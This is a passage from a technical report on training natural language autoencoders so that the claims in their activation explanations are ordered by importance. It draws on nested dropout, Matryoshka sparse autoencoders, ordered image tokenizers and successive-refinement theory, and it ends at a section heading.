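Another participant pointed to Matryoshka sparse autoencoders. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues designed them because general features in a large dictionary tend to split into more specific ones or get absorbed by them (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). A shorter account, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, describes the nested design. One autoencoder reconstructs the input from the whole dictionary, another from the first half, another from the first quarter, and so on, and training adds up their losses. Training favors putting broad features first because the first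 features count in every loss, while the last count in only one.

For an NLA, the equivalent is to add up the reconstruction errors at fixed prefixes, say after 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same objective as random truncation with $K$ limited to those four values. Scoring all four prefixes of every explanation removes the randomness from sampling $K$. However, the objective doesn't reward the order of claims that end between two cut points, so a claim that finishes at token 17 counts as much as one that finishes at token 32.

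The person who proposed the series of NLAs objected to fixed cuts because they can't adapt to the activation. A feature in a sparse autoencoder should mean the same thing in every context, so it makes sense to fix its place in advance, but explanations differ in how much space they need. Suppose two activations each represent five named things, and the names take 2 tokens each in one and 5 in the other. A cut at 16 tokens would keep the whole first list but remove two names from the second. Training would push the verbalizer to squeeze the second list into unnatural or vague wording. A length penalty is more flexible, since the verbalizer can keep writing as long as each name's benefit exceeds the penalty for its length.

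The objection also applies to random truncation, but less strongly when the cuts are spread evenly. The text then has no single length to fit, and a longer name only makes a claim less likely to be kept.

The objector's own solution was to let the verbalizer choose the cut points. It would have special separator tokens to mark the end of the coarsest description, then the end of the next level of detail, and so on. Each separator would add a term to the loss. If the separators are at positions $s_1, \dots, s_M$, with $s_0 = 0$, the loss for one explanation is

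$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\lVert h - R(z_{\le s_m})\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(s_m - s_{m-1})\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a token. Taken literally, this has a flaw. The length penalties add up to $\lambda s_M$, the price of the whole text, regardless of where the earlier separators are. Moving an earlier separator towards the end therefore costs nothing and lets the reconstructor see more. The best strategy is to put all the separators at the end, and then the order earns no reward at all.

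A larger per-token penalty in the earlier segments fixes this. Consider the example of claims A and B again, with two separators and a starting error of 1. If the penalty is 0.005 per token throughout, the loss is 1.17 when A comes before the first separator and B after it, but 1.07 when both claims come before it, so the separators end up next to each other. If the penalty is 0.035 per token in the first segment and 0.005 in the second, the losses are 1.47 and 1.49, so the best text has A, a separator, and then B. As with random truncation, the result depends on numbers that the developer picks, but the separators would at least show a reader where one level of detail ends and the next begins.

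### What developers have trained so far

No published NLA appears to use the series of penalties, the fixed prefixes or the separators, so all three remain untested. *Anthropic が提案する LLM の内部状態を自然言語で説明可能にした Natural Language Autoencoders* (Kitada, 2026), a set of lecture slides in Japanese, lists the future work that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose. The list includes penalties for invented details, rewards for readable writing, and smaller NLAs that pick out the tokens worth a closer look, but not truncation. It also includes measuring the effect of deleting individual claims, which could rank them without any change to the training.

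Bazzani and Mossing's "multiscale training" works on activations instead of text. In a quarter of the training examples, they average the activations over windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens so that one explanation can cover a longer stretch of a transcript.

syvb's two NLAs are the only known tests of random truncation. *NLA ordered-features* cuts between features, which should favor total gain, while *NLA v3* cuts at uniformly random tokens, which should favor gain per token. The two rules could therefore put a long, informative claim in different places for the same activation.

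The informal result from *NLA v3* fits the theory reasonably well. An added direction at right angles to the original activation makes up about 8% of the squared length of the sum if it is 0.3 times as long as the activation, and half if it is equally long. Ranking by gain would therefore make a trait enter the list at roughly the first level and reach the top line at roughly the second. But an ordinary NLA might also mention a stronger trait earlier, so the result doesn't establish that the cuts are responsible.

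## Nested dropout and the case where the order is unique

When text is truncated at random, the best order of claims can depend on their lengths and on the truncation distribution. A linear autoencoder is a simpler case. If its data vary by a different amount in each principal direction, random truncation has exactly one best order, which depends on neither factor. The proof relies on several properties that explanations lack, and these help locate where a ranking of claims could go wrong.

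### Dropping every unit after a random one

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers, each produced by a *hidden unit*, and then rebuilds the input from that list. The half of the network that rebuilds the input, called the decoder, has the same job as the reconstructor in an NLA. The units in an ordinary autoencoder have no order, so swapping units 3 and 7, along with their connections, would leave the output unchanged.

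Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, introduced a way to give the units an order. Ordinary dropout, a common training technique, flips a separate coin for each unit and switches off the losers. *Nested dropout* draws a single index $b$ and switches off every unit after it. Unit 7 therefore never appears without units 1 to 6, and it can specialize in whatever they leave out. If $p(b)$ is the probability of stopping after unit $b$ and $C_b$ is the reconstruction error from the first $b$ units, training minimizes

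$$C = \sum_{b=1}^{K} p(b)\,C_b$$

Nested dropout is random truncation applied to hidden units instead of tokens. Rippel and colleagues chose a $p(b)$ with a constant stopping rate, like the 20% rule for text.

Nested dropout was designed to produce codes that still work when shortened. One intended use was image search, where a program can look up the first few bits of a code and read more only if too many images match. Another was video streaming, where each viewer receives as much of the code as their connection allows. For video, $p(b)$ is the share of viewers at each connection speed. For explanations, it would be the share of readers who stop at each point in the text, which a developer could measure.

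### Why only one order is best

The theorem covers a semi-linear autoencoder, which has a linear decoder and an encoder that is either linear or linear followed by a sigmoid. A sigmoid is a function that maps each number into a fixed range. The theorem also requires every cut to have a probability above zero and the decoder to be orthonormal, which means the directions it assigns to the units are perpendicular and have length 1. Under these conditions, the best solution is principal component analysis (PCA), with the components in order. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on.

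A linear decoder that can use only $b$ numbers is known to do best when those numbers locate the input along the first $b$ principal directions. The PCA list achieves this at every cut, because removing the last of the top five directions, for example, leaves the top four. It therefore minimizes every $C_b$ in the sum, so no other solution can have a lower total. Any solution with the same total must also be optimal at every cut, because it can't make up for a loss at one cut by doing better than PCA at another.

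That is enough to fix what each unit does. A linear decoder adds up the contributions of its units, so the contribution of unit $b$ is the difference between the best reconstruction from $b$ units and the best one from $b-1$. If $x$ is the input, $\hat{x}_b$ its best reconstruction from $b$ units, and $q_b$ the $b$-th principal direction, then

$$\hat{x}_b - \hat{x}_{b-1} = (q_b^\top x)\,q_b$$

This leaves only the scale undetermined, because a unit could double its output while the decoder halved the corresponding weight. Requiring the decoder to be orthonormal fixes the scale.

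The answer does not depend on the truncation distribution because the same order is best at every cut. In the earlier example of the short claim and the long claim, the best order depended on the cut. In the linear case, ordering the units also does not increase reconstruction error when all of them are present, since every optimal solution for nested dropout is also optimal for the ordinary autoencoder.

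The distribution must include every cut because the order of two adjacent units matters only if training sometimes cuts between them. The same is true of claims.

Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, state two qualifications that Rippel and colleagues leave out. The sign of each unit is arbitrary, since flipping both the unit and its direction changes nothing, but this doesn't affect a ranking. The variances along the principal directions must also be distinct, which does affect a ranking.

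### A worked case in two dimensions

Suppose the data are points in a plane, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and no correlation between the two. An ordinary linear autoencoder with two units can rebuild every point exactly using any pair of perpendicular directions, so its reconstruction error doesn't favor the axes. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) describes the general case, in which an ordinary linear autoencoder learns the space that the top principal directions span, but not the directions themselves.

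Now keep only the first unit, and suppose that its direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the horizontal. The error is the variance in the perpendicular direction:

$$4\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1 + 3\sin^2\theta$$

The same calculation works for other variances:

| Variances | First unit on the main axis | Turned by 45° | Turned by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2.6 and 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
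| 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With variances of 4 and 1, a cut after the first unit strongly favors the main axis. No direction is better than another if the variances are equal, so there is no best order and training produces an arbitrary one.

The middle row, with variances of 2.6 and 2.4, is more troublesome because a best order exists but is hard to find from data. In this report's terms, the order is well defined but not stable. If someone draws 100 points from a normal distribution with these variances, the difference between the two sample variances has a standard error of about 0.5, while the true difference is only 0.2. In roughly a third of such samples, the main axis would lie closer to the vertical than to the horizontal, and an autoencoder trained on the sample would learn nearly the reverse order. It would take about 2,400 points to bring this down to one sample in forty.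 With variances of 4 and 1, it would happen in fewer than one in a million samples of 100 points.

The errors in the 45° column also depend on the decoder being orthonormal. A decoder trained to minimize the error from that one tilted unit could lean towards the main axis and reduce the error in the first row from 2.5 to 1.6. The reconstructor in an NLA can adapt in the same way and partly compensate for a poor order, which weakens the incentive to find a good one.

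### Units that training rarely reaches

The theorem describes the best solution but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In one experiment by Rippel and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 units had a 10% chance of stopping after each unit. Training got past unit 50 about 0.5% of the time and reached unit 100 about three times in 100,000, so the last units hardly learned anything.

The remedy, *unit sweeping*, works because early units rarely train alongside late ones and so converge without them. Once the first unit has converged, the training program freezes it and moves on to the second. An NLA has no direct equivalent, because the same weights write every claim and a developer can't freeze the first claim alone. A developer could instead have a frozen copy of the verbalizer write the opening and train the current verbalizer only on the continuation.

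Rippel and colleagues also found that a penalty of constant strength overwhelms the late units, because their share of the reconstruction signal is so small. They adjusted the penalty for each unit to keep the two in proportion. The same problem probably arises in text, where the penalty for drifting from the warm start could overwhelm late claims.

Bao and colleagues found that even the units training does reach can take a very long time to line up. They replaced the random cut with its exact average, to remove the noise, and calculated the *condition number* of the loss at the best solution. This is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature, and gradient descent is slow when it is large. If the $k$ units have variances from $\sigma_1^2$ down to $\sigma_k^2$, the condition number is at least

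$$\frac{8\,\sigma_1^2\,(k-1)^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_k^2}$$

even with the best possible truncation distribution. For two units, this gives about 11 if the variances are 4 and 1, and 104 if they are 2.6 and 2.4. For 20 units with variances between 4 and 1, it is about 3,900. In a test on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, the method failed to line up a large hidden layer within 50,000 passes through the data.

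The reconstruction error barely shows the problem, because it falls quickly as the units find the right space and then stays almost flat while they slowly rotate into place. Bao and colleagues got much faster results by adding an explicit rotation to each update, though their method's speed near the solution still depends on the smallest gap between variances. Size is less of a problem for a verbalizer that lists ten claims, but a developer who sees the FVE level off still can't conclude that the order has settled.

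### Flows and learned cut points

The theorem doesn't apply to nonlinear models, and their results depend on design choices unrelated to the data. Bekasov and Murray (2020), in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, added nested dropout to normalizing flows, which are networks that can run exactly in reverse and so need as many hidden units as inputs. Their first test was still linear. The data had three dimensions with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so the best order was known and the variances were far apart.

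Two versions of the linear map were each trained from ten starting points. One matched PCA's error every time, at 0.037 with one unit and 0.003 with two. The other matched PCA with one unit but averaged 0.008 with two, and the result varied between runs because this version contained a random permutation that training couldn't change. Both versions could model the data equally well, so an order can be unstable even when the variances determine the right one.

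On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, nested dropout greatly improved reconstructions from the first 250 of 1,024 units, but the log probability that the flow assigned to new images got about 4% worse. The flow's units were already partly ordered before any nested dropout, because its architecture processes some units more than others. Part of the final order therefore came from the architecture rather than from truncation, much as part of the order in NLA explanations comes from their template.

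In *Variational Nested Dropout*, Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021) objected that people were choosing the truncation distribution by hand. In their method, unit $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of staying if the unit before it stays, so it survives with probability $\pi_1\pi_2\cdots\pi_i$. A smooth approximation lets training adjust these probabilities along with the rest of the network. They report better image reconstruction and more varied generated images than comparable models produce, but they don't prove that the resulting order is unique. Learning the distribution wouldn't change the order in a linear autoencoder, but for text it could change which claim comes first, and the developer would no longer know in advance what order training would reward.

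### Ordered dictionaries of features

Within interpretability, the method closest to nested dropout is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues tested both fixed prefixes of the dictionary and prefixes of random size, and the random version is nearly the same as nested dropout. The absorption they wanted to prevent was clear in one small language model. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including names. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a new feature for that name had taken over. Nested training discourages this because the early features have to reconstruct "Lily" without the later one.

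The method worked in an artificial test where the true features formed a tree. An ordinary sparse autoencoder switched off the parent feature when one of its children was active, while the Matryoshka version kept it on and recovered the true features almost exactly. On the open model Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka version had much less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the method didn't remove the problems entirely, and proposes further steps to reduce redundancy and keep the meanings of features stable.

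Training with a few fixed prefixes determines which group a feature belongs to but not its place within the group. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) use every possible prefix instead. They prove that this makes the order of the features unique, provided that the set of features is itself unique apart from natural symmetries. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, their dictionaries were more consistent than Matryoshka ones.

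The nested dropout result is the strongest known uniqueness result outside PCA, but it assumes a fixed set of features. Given that set, ordering the features leaves no further ambiguity. A verbalizer can split one observation into two claims, merge two into one, or describe the same thing from another angle, so even the set of items to be ranked isn't fixed.

### Image tokenizers that lose their tails

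Image tokenizers are the systems most like a truncated explanation. They turn a picture into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary so that a network similar to a language model can generate pictures. Older tokenizers assign each token to a patch of the image. Several recent ones produce a sequence of tokens that are not tied to patches, and cut off the end of the sequence at random during training.

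Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues (2025), in *FlexTok*, trained a tokenizer of this kind with up to 256 tokens. The first few tokens capture what the picture shows, such as a gray bird or a mountain scene, and later ones add details such as the position of each person. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) decoded the first token alone, nine times for each of several values. The pictures from a given value showed the same kind of thing, such as plants, bags or furniture.

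Bachmann and colleagues also tried cutting only after 1, 2, 4, 8 tokens and so on up to 256, because uniform cuts rarely keep the last tokens. As with fixed prefixes for text, some of the order goes unrewarded, in this case the order among tokens 129 to 256.

In *One-D-Piece*, Miwa, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tested the order separately by replacing one token at a time with a random one and measuring how much the picture changed. The first tokens had by far the largest effect, and the last had almost none. In TiTok, a comparable tokenizer without tail-dropping, the effects were scattered across the sequence. This is good evidence that tail-dropping can make a token's position reflect its importance for reconstruction, at least between the two ends of a long sequence.

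The ordered tokenizer was more flexible but performed worse than one trained for a fixed length. With 32 tokens, the largest version of One-D-Piece scored 3.23, while a TiTok trained for exactly 32 tokens scored 2.21 (lower is better). The proof for linear autoencoders requires one solution that is best at every cut, and training apparently didn't produce one for these tokenizers. *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026) reports that constant nested dropout made the tokens easier to predict but slightly worsened the generated images, so its tokenizer uses nested dropout in only half of training.

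*Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* (Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş, 2026) casts more doubt on whether the order is unique. It compares two tokenizers trained with the same objective and uniform cuts. In one, each token starts as an image patch, while in the other the tokens have no assigned place. The patch tokens mostly kept their original layout, and only some of the earliest spread their influence over more of the image. The influence of tokens without an assigned place was generally more spread out, and many of the late ones had little effect.

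Despite this, the two tokenizers reconstructed pixels almost equally well at most lengths. On a logarithmic scale of pixel accuracy where higher is better, they scored 17.15 and 17.22 with 64 tokens, and 19.53 and 19.35 with all 256. Their architectures differ, so the two layouts aren't strictly alternative solutions to the same problem. But the results suggest that quite different arrangements can perform almost equally well under nested dropout, and that the starting arrangement influences which one training produces. An NLA starts from the template of its warm start, so the order of its claims may also depend on that template.

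A declining importance curve is weak evidence of a unique order. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images*, claim a mathematical guarantee that each token explains less variance than the one before. But they caution that training may settle on an arbitrary structure with this property, in which the early tokens mix the subject of the picture with low-level detail. They avoid this by changing the decoder, so the decoder partly determines which information comes first.

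Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Tail-dropping for Adaptive Visual Tokenization*, first cut the token sequence at a random point between 160 and 256 tokens. This gives no incentive to order the first 160, because they are always kept. They then train the tokenizer to predict the probability of keeping each token for each picture, and penalize any rise in that probability from one token to the next. The predicted probabilities fall along the sequence largely because of this penalty.

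### One order for the dataset or one for each input

In PCA, unit 1 represents the same direction for every input. It comes first because that direction matters most on average, but it may not matter most for a particular input. In the earlier example of a plane with variances of 4 and 1, keeping only the first unit for the point (0.5, 2) leaves a squared error of 4, while keeping only the second leaves 0.25. If the data follow a normal distribution, the second coordinate is larger in magnitude than the first for about 30% of points, so the order is wrong for those points even though it is unique and correct for the dataset as a whole.

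A reader of an explanation wants the order for one activation. The verbalizer can provide it in principle, because its first claim can be about a rabbit in one text and an unclosed parenthesis in the next. Choosing the better coordinate for each point would reduce the average error after one unit from 1 to about 0.61, but the decoder would also need a label identifying the coordinate. A fixed order makes that label unnecessary, whereas a claim has to use some of its words to name its subject.

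Ties are also a problem for individual activations. The two variances in this example differ by a factor of four, but for about 5% of points the two coordinates are within 10% of each other in size, so ranking them would mean very little.

The two kinds of order can even be opposites. A Matryoshka dictionary tends to put general features first because they are active in many inputs. For a single activation, a specific claim such as "a comic poem about a rabbit" implies the general one, "a poem", and gives the reconstructor more information. Unless its extra length outweighs this advantage, random truncation should put the specific claim first, even though a dictionary trained on the same activations would put it last.

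*Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (Bertens, 2016) is the best precedent for ranking within an input. For each input, the network sorts its hidden units from most to least active. It then reconstructs the input from the top unit, the top two, the top three and so on, and training reduces the sum of the reconstruction errors. Bertens describes this as nested dropout without the randomness, applied to the sorted units. On small patches of photographs, a network with 169 units learned to reconstruct a patch from only a few units, and the highest-ranked units reduced the error most.

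Bertens compares the method to PCA but doesn't prove that its solution is unique. The comparison with an NLA is also imperfect, because the network sorts units by activity using a built-in rule. If two units swap strengths, they swap places automatically, and each still represents the same feature. A verbalizer has to learn both what to name and where to put it, from a reward that covers the whole prefix.

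## Successive refinement and the cost of putting the short version first

A hidden unit in a linear autoencoder passes on its value exactly, so a cut either keeps a feature whole or removes it. An explanation, by contrast, can describe a feature roughly in two words or precisely in twenty, so a verbalizer with limited space must allocate detail among features as well as put one first. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with approximate descriptions, covers the numerical version of this problem, including whether the best short description can also be the opening of the best long one.

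### Rate and distortion

A *source* produces random data, such as numbers or vectors. An encoder turns the data into a message in bits, and a decoder approximately rebuilds the data from it. The *rate* $R$ is the length of the message in bits per number, and the *distortion* $D$ is here the average squared error. In an NLA, the verbalizer is the encoder, the reconstructor is the decoder, and the loss is the distortion. The rate has no exact counterpart, because tokens differ in how much information they carry. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows at most about 17 bits per token, and readable English uses only a fraction of that.

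The *rate-distortion function* $R(D)$ is the lowest rate at which any code can keep the distortion down to $D$:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\le D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Here $X$ is the original, $\hat{X}$ is the reconstruction, and $d$ measures the error between them. The mutual information $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the average number of bits the reconstruction provides about the original. The minimum is over every way of producing reconstructions whose average error is at most $D$. The inverse function, $D(R)$, gives the lowest distortion at each rate. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018) point out in *Analog-to-Digital Compression* that $D(R)$ doesn't account for whether anyone could build the encoder.

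For a normally distributed (Gaussian) source with variance $\sigma^2$ and squared error, the function is simple:

$$D(R) = \sigma^2\,2^{-2R}$$

With no message, the decoder outputs the average and the error is $\sigma^2$. Each bit per number divides the error by four, so the FVE would be 0.75 after one bit and 0.94 after two.

### When a short message can open a long one

Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, considered a sender who has described some data as briefly as possible at distortion $D_1$, and then learns that the receiver needs a lower distortion $D_2$. The sender can add to the message but can't change what was already sent. If the original message and the addition together need only $R(D_2)$ bits, the minimum for distortion $D_2$, then sending the short version first required no extra bits. A source is *successively refinable* if this is possible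 for every such pair of distortions.

Their theorem gives the exact condition. Let $\hat{X}_1$ be the coarse reconstruction and $\hat{X}_2$ the fine one, each the best possible at its own rate. Refinement without loss is possible if and only if some such pair satisfies

$$p(\hat{x}_1,\hat{x}_2\mid x) = p(\hat{x}_2\mid x)\,p(\hat{x}_1\mid \hat{x}_2)$$

This is a *Markov condition*. It means that someone could produce the coarse reconstruction from the fine one alone, perhaps with some random choices. The coarse version therefore can't contain any information about the original that the fine version lacks. When the condition fails, some of the early bits no longer help once the rest of the message arrives.

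*Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources* (2017) explains the condition in terms of remaining uncertainty. The addendum reduces the uncertainty that the short message left. When the condition holds, the uncertainty after both parts is the same as after a single ideal message.

For explanations, the analogous question is whether someone without access to an activation could write its best 20-token explanation by summarizing its best 150-token one. A literal summary would still repeat material that appears later. An ideal code does not need this repetition, because the addendum only has to supply what the opening leaves out.

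### Gaussian data and the limits of the theorem

Gaussian data with squared error pass the test. Suppose the first message uses $R_1$ bits per number, which leaves an error of $D_1 = \sigma^2 2^{-2R_1}$. In the ideal code, this leftover error is itself Gaussian, with variance $D_1$, and is independent of the first reconstruction. The sender can therefore treat it as a new source and spend the remaining $R_2 - R_1$ bits on it:

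$$D_2 = D_1\,2^{-2(R_2-R_1)} = \sigma^2\,2^{-2R_1}\,2^{-2(R_2-R_1)} = \sigma^2\,2^{-2R_2}$$

This equals the distortion of a single message of $R_2$ bits. The same step can be repeated on the new leftover, and *Successive Refinement on Trees*, by Venkataramani, Kramer and Goyal, confirms that Gaussian sources stay refinable over more than two stages. The additional stages matter here because random truncation can cut a text at many points.

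Nesting also makes the encoder's search easier. To describe a block of ten numbers at two bits each, an encoder using an ordinary code has to compare about a million candidates, while one using a nested code with two stages of one bit per number compares 1,024 candidates in each stage.

All of this relies on long blocks, in which the encoder picks one message for thousands of numbers at once. Equitz and Cover show that the result fails for a single Gaussian number. With a variance of 1, the best use of one bit is to send the sign, which leaves an error of 0.363 instead of the ideal 0.25. The best use of two bits is to divide the line into four intervals, with cuts at 0 and ±0.98, which refines the sign. But the best eight intervals have cuts at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75, with none at ±0.98, so the best three-bit description doesn't begin with the best two-bit one.

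The loss in this case is a little under 1%, whichever set of intervals is chosen first. Keeping the best four intervals and splitting each in two gives an error of 0.0348 after three bits, compared with 0.0345 for the best eight. Starting from the best eight and merging them in pairs raises the two-bit error from 0.1175 to 0.1185.

Explaining an activation is closer to encoding the single number than the long block, because the verbalizer describes one activation at a time. The verbalizer also has to write in English, while the messages in these proofs can be any string of bits, whether or not a person could understand it. We can therefore use the theorems to suggest what to look for in an ordered explanation, but they don't prove anything about sentences.

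### Sources that cannot be refined without loss

Some sources are not successively refinable, even with long blocks and ideal codes. Equitz and Cover's example has three possible values, 1, 2 and 3, where 2 is rare and the error is the distance between the guess and the truth. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. With almost no information, 2 is a good guess because it is never off by more than 1, so the best coarse description uses it. At a somewhat higher rate, the best description uses only 1 and 3.

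The Markov condition fails because the coarse description contains a little information about the rare value, 2, that the finer one drops. When the coarse description gives 2, the true value is slightly more likely than usual to be 2. In the finer description, that probability is 0.10 whether the guess is 1 or 3, so nobody could recover the coarse description from the finer one. The proof covers every case in which the middle value has a probability below about 0.17.

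Such failures can occur even with squared error. Chow and Berger (1997), in *Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures*, showed that refinement fails for an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance and opposite means. This mixture may be more relevant to activations than a single Gaussian. If a feature is either present or absent and other activity adds noise, the values along its direction would form two clusters of roughly this kind, though usually not of equal size.

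Rimoldi (1994), in *Successive refinement of information*, worked out all the combinations of rates that are possible when refinement isn't free. The first message must carry at least $I(X;\hat{X}_1)$ bits per number, and the complete message at least

$$I(X;\hat{X}_1,\hat{X}_2) = I(X;\hat{X}_2) + I(X;\hat{X}_1\mid\hat{X}_2)$$

The last term is the information that the coarse version adds for someone who already has the fine one. It is zero exactly when the Markov condition holds. Otherwise the sender has to transmit those extra bits or choose a different coarse or fine version that wastes fewer.

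Lastras and Berger (2001) proved a limit on this waste in *All sources are nearly successively refinable*. For squared error, some nested code always uses at most half a bit per number more than the ideal at each of two stages. If the short version has to be ideal, the long one needs at most one extra bit per number. These limits hold for every source whose numbers are independent draws from one distribution, and for every pair of distortions. Feng and Effros (2003) tightened these limits in *Improved bounds for the rate loss of multiresolution source codes* and added the case in which the long version has to be ideal.

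| Priority | Extra bits per number, short version | Extra bits per number, long version |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions equally | below 0.3802 | below 0.3802 |
| Short version ideal | 0 | below 0.7250 |
| Long version ideal | below 1.1610 | 0 |

"Nearly refinable" is a fair description when the message has several bits for each number, but an explanation has far fewer. If an activation has 4,000 coordinates, a loss of 0.38 bits for each would total 1,520 bits. A 150-token explanation would need more than 10 bits per token to carry that much, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful here.

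A cruder argument gives a better limit. A verbalizer with 150 tokens could write the best possible 20-token explanation, then start again and write the best possible 130-token one. A reconstructor that received the whole text could ignore the opening. An ideal 20-token opening therefore never has to make the full text worse by more than the difference between the best 130-token explanation and the best 150-token one. This argument assumes that both models are well trained, but it doesn't require long blocks or Gaussian data. The limit gets weaker as the number of cut points grows, because every restart uses up more of the text.

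The theory also allows the decoder to combine the stages in any way. Tuncel and Rose (2003), in *Additive Successive Refinement*, studied the simpler decoders common in practice, which add up one contribution per stage. Some sources that can be refined without loss with an unrestricted decoder incur a loss with an additive one. A reconstructor isn't limited to adding up the claims, because it processes the whole prefix together, and a later claim can change how it uses an earlier one.

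### Two features and a fixed number of bits

The examples so far involve one kind of number. An activation contains many features of different strengths, and the simplest model of that is a pair of independent Gaussian components with variances 4 and 1. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ now stand for the bits spent on each component. The total distortion is

$$D = 4\cdot 2^{-2R_1} + 1\cdot 2^{-2R_2}$$

A small amount of extra rate reduces a component's error in proportion to the error that remains, so it should always go to the component with the larger error. At first, that is the component with variance 4, until its error falls to 1. This takes exactly one bit and reduces the total distortion from 5 to 2.

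Now the two errors are equal, so the components share all further bits equally. After two bits in total, each has an error of 0.5 and the distortion is 1. After three bits, the distortion is 0.5.

This rule is known as *reverse water-filling*. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) restates it for any number of components. Every component with a variance above a certain level has an error equal to that level, and the others get no bits. If the components are correlated, the encoder first rotates the data to the principal directions that PCA finds.

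Leaving out a weak component can thus be better than encoding it roughly. Kipnis and colleagues describe a similar effect in sound recording. With a fixed number of bits per second, a recorder may do better to take fewer samples than perfect recovery would require. It loses the weak high frequencies but can store each sample more accurately.

The ideal message for the pair starts with a rough version of the large component, then introduces the small one while adding more detail to the large one. In words, this might become "about an animal", then "a rhyming poem", then "the animal is a rabbit". The animal comes both first and third, so it has no single rank. PCA avoids this because each unit gives its number in full.

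The order in which components *first* appear is still meaningful in this model. As the rate increases, a component enters when the falling level reaches its variance, so components with different variances enter from largest to smallest. The number of bits each component receives is also informative. Of the two bits that reduce the distortion to 1, the large component gets 1.5 and the small one gets 0.5. If an explanation returns to earlier topics, it would make more sense to compare when each topic is first mentioned and how much total space it gets than to compare the positions of individual sentences.

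### Many orders with the same ending

Gaussian data are refinable, so putting the short version first makes the full message no longer and no less accurate. The same final message can still begin in many different ways, so refinability does not imply a single correct order like the one in PCA.

Here are three ways to allocate the two bits across the pair. Each ends with 1.5 bits for the large component and 0.5 for the small one. The entries show the FVE if the message stops at each point.

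| Order of the contents | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large component roughly, then both together | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| All of the large component, then the small one | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| All of the small component, then the large one | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The full message is equally good in every row, so the orders differ only when the message is cut short. If the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 bits, the first order beats the last by an average of 0.10 in FVE, but it beats the middle one by only 0.003. Training with random truncation would therefore strongly reward putting the large component first but barely reward returning to it later. A verbalizer might well finish one topic before starting the next just because it learned to write that way during the warm start.

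*Successive Refinement of Gaussian Projections* (Op ’t Veld and Gastpar, 2014) studies such alternative openings in general. A user first requests only the parts of the data that interest them, then decides whether to get the rest. For Gaussian data, sending those parts first adds no bits to the total, provided that the opening isn't more precise than the final message needs. In the example, the opening can describe the small component down to an error of 0.5 without adding bits. If it goes down to 0.25, reaching a total distortion of 1 takes about 2.21 bits instead of 2.

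The opening doesn't even have to describe the two components separately. By their formula, a sender could begin with just over one bit about the sum of the components and still reach a distortion of 1 with two bits in total. Stopping after that opening would give an FVE of 0.52, compared with 0.61 for the best opening of the same length. The full message therefore doesn't determine what the first claim is about or the order of the claims.

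In the Gaussian model, a text could begin with the features an auditor cares about, even if they account for little of the activation, without making the full text less accurate. However, ordinary random truncation wouldn't favor such an opening.

### When the opening competes with the full text

When the best short message can't be extended into the best long one, training with random truncation has to compromise between the quality of the full text and that of its opening. For the single Gaussian number, the best place for the cut in question is 0.98 with two bits and 1.05 with three, and the designer can choose any point in between. The more often training stops after two bits, the closer the best compromise is to 0.98. The truncation distribution then affects what the message contains as well as the order of its parts. In an explanation, a vague claim that works well alone might displace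 two precise claims that would be better together. The same problem arises for sets of claims that overlap.

The gap between One-D-Piece and the fixed-length TiTok suggests that the loss from nesting can be much larger than 1%, though some of the gap may come from the difficulty of training or other differences between the two systems. For an NLA, the closest equivalent would be the difference in full-text FVE between two runs with the same warm start and amount of training, one with truncation and one without.

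The extra length can also depend on what a reader wants from each part. In *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*, Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues limit the error in each component separately instead of limiting the total. Independent Gaussian components are still refinable under this rule, but correlated pairs sometimes aren't. When the short message has to be ideal, the complete message can need up to 0.161 extra bits, or close to 0.5 if the first part has to describe only one component and the second part only the other.

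The features of a real activation are often correlated, as features for comic poetry and rhyme would be. A text that must first satisfy a reader interested in one feature, and then a reader interested in the other, may therefore be longer than one written for both readers from the start.

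## How embedded image codecs order their bits

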